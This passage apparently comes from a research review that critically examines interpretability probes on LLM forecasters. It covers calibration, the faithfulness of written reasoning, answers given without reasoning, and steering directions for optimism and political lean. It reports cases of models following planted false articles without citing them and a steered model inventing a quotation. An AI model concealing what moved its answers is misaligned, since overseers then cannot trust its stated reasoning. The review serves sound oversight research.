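| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | Ranking, probe | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
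| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. It was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

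The result for this model doesn't establish that it believes different probabilities from the ones it states, because the probe's better calibration may come from the record of right and wrong answers that the researchers fitted it to. Anyone with that record could correct the stated probabilities without looking inside the model, by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. This would remove much of the calibration error without changing the ranking, and the probe differs from the stated probabilities in roughly the same way. Similarly, a friend who knows that someone is right 70% of the time when she says 93% can make better-calibrated predictions than she does, but this doesn't mean that she secretly believes 70%.

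A fair test would compare the probe with stated probabilities corrected in this way. Sarfati and colleagues made this comparison for competition mathematics but not for forecasts, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that a simple correction can explain much of a probe's apparent advantage. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered yes every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, which suggests hidden knowledge, but much of the same information was available in the probabilities the model gave to yes and no. Ranking conclusions by how strongly the model preferred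 yes placed valid ones above invalid ones 89% of the time. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

When models wrote their own conclusions, Villuri and colleagues could predict which were correct from ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, at least as well as from activations. A probe on a forecaster should therefore have to outperform both the corrected probabilities and predictions made from the visible text.

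The evidence that activations contain information beyond the stated probabilities is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air. The probe's ranking score was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated probabilities. Correcting those probabilities could not have closed the gap, because this kind of correction doesn't change their order. The probe still had a clear advantage on answers whose reasoning didn't already contain a probability. GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning often contained a draft of the answer, and without those cases, chance could explain the probe's advantage in ranking.

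Even then, the extra information may not be the model's own probability. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster ranked answers almost as well (about 0.76) at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned at all. The model's accuracy depended heavily on the articles, at 86% to 94% when they contained the right answer and 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles point clearly to one answer, or whether the question is an easy type. If the model gives the housing bill a 70% chance and the probe's estimate is 55%, the 55% means that answers with similar activations were right 55% of the time, which doesn't show that the model would bet at those odds.

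Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the activations of three small open models answering factual and mathematical questions. They found one direction in the activations that predicted how often a model would be right and another that predicted the confidence it would state. A direction here is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations, like the weights of a probe. In the model they analysed most closely, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). Adding the confidence direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B raised its average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 45% to 86%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 18%.

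This suggests that the signal that predicts a right answer is at least partly separate from the one that produces the stated number, much as a model's verb tenses can imply one year while it states another. But the small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because two sets of weights can be at right angles and still give correlated results if the activations they use are correlated.

### Whether the written reasoning reveals what moved a forecast

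Removing an article that affects a forecast should normally change the model's written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B by removing one article at a time from 354 questions, for a total of 1,303 cases. In 460 of them, the average stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated answers to the original prompt.

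Some of the 107 may be due to chance, because each average came from only three answers. If repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, two such averages will differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time even if nothing has changed, and 460 is 35% of 1,303. The medical models that Yamin and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Removing articles clearly had some effect, because the reasoning usually changed more than repetition would explain, but in some of the 107 cases the removed article may have had no influence that could appear in the reasoning. Comparing two sets of three answers to the unchanged prompt would show how many shifts of this size to expect by chance.

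Unchanged wording also doesn't necessarily mean that the model left out its real reasons. Suppose the model reads two articles reporting growing support for the housing bill, writes that the bill has growing support, and gives it a 70% chance. When it reads only one of the articles, it writes the same sentence but gives 60%. The researchers measured change by comparing words and sequences of characters, so they would count this as a hidden influence, even though fewer reports are a good reason for less confidence. Their method could also miss a real change, because the stated probability refers to whatever answer the model gives. A switch from 60% on one court to 60% on another would count as no movement.

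The probe tracked movements in the stated probability better than the reasoning text did, with a rank correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.22 for the text. In the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector.

The 0.22 correlation covers only the removals, while the 0.57 also includes 489 cases in which the researchers inserted a false article. Inserted articles usually had a strong influence, and mixing large effects with small ones can raise a correlation. The probe's input also included the prompt, so removing an article changed that input directly. The probe's estimate could fall because the prompt contained less evidence, whether or not the model had concealed anything. The name "lie detector" would be better justified if the probe predicted the change in the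 forecast more accurately than a program given both versions of the prompt and the reasoning.

The false articles produced a very different result. Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each question and judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned it. The forecaster followed the false article and cited it on 81.2% of questions. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but did not follow it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%). These figures count the article as mentioned if any of the three answers to a question mentioned it. Of the individual answers that followed the article, 3.8% did not mention it.

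The 23% and the 2.5% measure different behaviours. An article written to mislead is conspicuous, while a removed article may have repeated information in the others. The researchers also looked for a citation in one test and for a change of wording in the other. The insertions do show that this model usually names a source that has strongly influenced it, even when the source is false.

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) compared a model's stated reasons with its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each tending to correspond to one recognisable concept. Gemma-2-9B read news articles and predicted whether each would raise or lower various economic measures. To weight each of 46 topics, such as monetary policy, the researchers multiplied the strength of the topic's features by how much a small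 change in them would alter the prediction. They also asked the model to weight the topics by importance. The two sets of weights partly agreed, but for four measures, including the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, chance could explain the agreement.

### Forecasts without any reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested what written reasoning contributes by preventing it. They inserted an empty reasoning section after each prompt, so the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B had to answer at once. Without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of test questions, and on 56% and 64% of the questions in two other sets. Its confidence barely changed. Average confidence on each test question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with and without reasoning, and did not generally rise or fall. Any overconfidence in this model must therefore be mostly present before it starts to reason.

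The 67% may understate how settled the answers were, because a model can also reach different answers when it reasons about the same question twice. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

The researchers also measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers before reasoning, using the entropy

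H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and about 0.69 if two share it equally. In the third of questions with the lowest H, the model was right 56% of the time after reasoning. In the third with the highest H, it was right 13% of the time, and the articles rarely contained the answer. Reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both the prompt and the model, which may be why it helped so little. Letting the model answer at once when its immediate answers were concentrated saved 30% to 47% of the text it would have produced, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

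An immediate answer shows what the model would say without reasoning. It doesn't prove that the answer is already fixed when the model does reason, and results differ on other tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points and made them answer. On questions that mainly require recall, the final answer was usually available from the start. On graduate-level science questions, early answers matched the final one much less often, and agreed with it gradually more often as the reasoning continued. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that probability estimates changed meaningfully as models reasoned. The forecaster's results may therefore be specific to its questions, since many of its forecasts depend on whether the articles contain the answer.

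### Finding optimism or political lean inside a model

A probe for correctness can't reveal optimism or political lean, because its labels contain neither. Researchers would need a direction that predicts the bias on new questions and changes forecasts when they alter it. To alter it, they add a multiple of the direction v to the activations h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Both conditions matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that being able to decode something from activations shows only an association, which researchers may mistake for evidence of control.

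In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) found some features associated with awareness of time and others associated with lookahead bias, then altered both kinds in a different subject area. Strengthening the time-awareness features substantially reduced lookahead bias. Altering the lookahead-bias features had no effect, so they were associated with the bias but did not cause it.

The closest attempt for optimism is the November 2026 version of *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. Chen and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B classify about 2.1 million short news alerts as good or bad for a company's share price. The unaltered model called 67.6% of them good. Weakening a feature linked to positive sentiment lowered this share to 58.4%, and strengthening the feature raised it to 77.4%. Telling the model to be less optimistic had a much cruder effect, cutting the share to 0.2% or less.

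Weakening the feature also improved a trading strategy based on the classifications, raising its Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51. The alerts that the model still called good had higher average returns than before, and those it called bad had average returns that were less negative. Both changes would occur if the model simply required better news before answering "good". Chen and colleagues interpret the results as a shift in this threshold.

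But a higher threshold needn't mean less optimism. The researchers chose the feature for its link to positive sentiment and did not test whether it predicted the model's errors on new questions. Every alert came with the same two answers, P for a positive return and N for a negative one, so the feature might have changed the model's preference for the letter P itself. Adding reversed questions would separate these explanations. Less optimism should move the answers to the original and reversed questions in opposite directions, while a change in response bias would move both the same way.

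Correcting a forecast by changing a model's activations doesn't show what caused the error. For the 2008 financial crisis, Gemma predicted that the Treasury bill rate would rise, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. When Chen and colleagues strengthened a feature for quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds, the model predicted a fall and mentioned the central bank's response. But strengthening that feature might lower interest rate forecasts in any period, including correct ones. Applying the same change to forecasts for years when rates rose would show whether it fixed a fault or only lowered the forecasts.

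The evidence on political lean is less directly about forecasting. When Tam altered the partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's claims about policies shifted accordingly. It completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of insurance for every American when pushed to the left. When pushed to the right, it called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a Republican congressman, in a quotation that appears to be invented. These are predictions of a kind, but the model stated no probabilities. The edit may also have changed the model's voice rather than its expectations, since the direction came from politicians' tweets and a model can imitate a politician without expecting what the politician predicts. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar control in several languages, but over political stances rather than predictions.

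A model's position along such a direction is also a poor measure of its political lean. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 84 prompts. The post-trained version's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side of zero, although its text was balanced. About two thirds of the score was a constant that didn't depend on the prompt. The feature that contributed most was for formal, numbered writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets, so a model could score as conservative because it often writes in that style.

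The same study shows why researchers need to test the exact model whose forecasts they want to explain. Tam strengthened features for partisan arguments in both the base model and the post-trained one. The base model's text about diversity programmes became hostile or supportive, depending on the feature, but the post-trained model still produced balanced descriptions.

To find a partisan lean in forecasts, researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that predicts how much its forecast changes when the parties in an election question are swapped. They would then test whether the direction also predicts this change for elections in other years and countries. If the direction contributes to the lean, weakening it should shrink the gap between the paired forecasts, while weakening a random direction of the same size should not. Researchers would also need to check the model's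 accuracy on other questions, because removing weights linked to sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources. Outside researchers can run this test only on models whose activations they can access, which excludes most of the leading commercial models.
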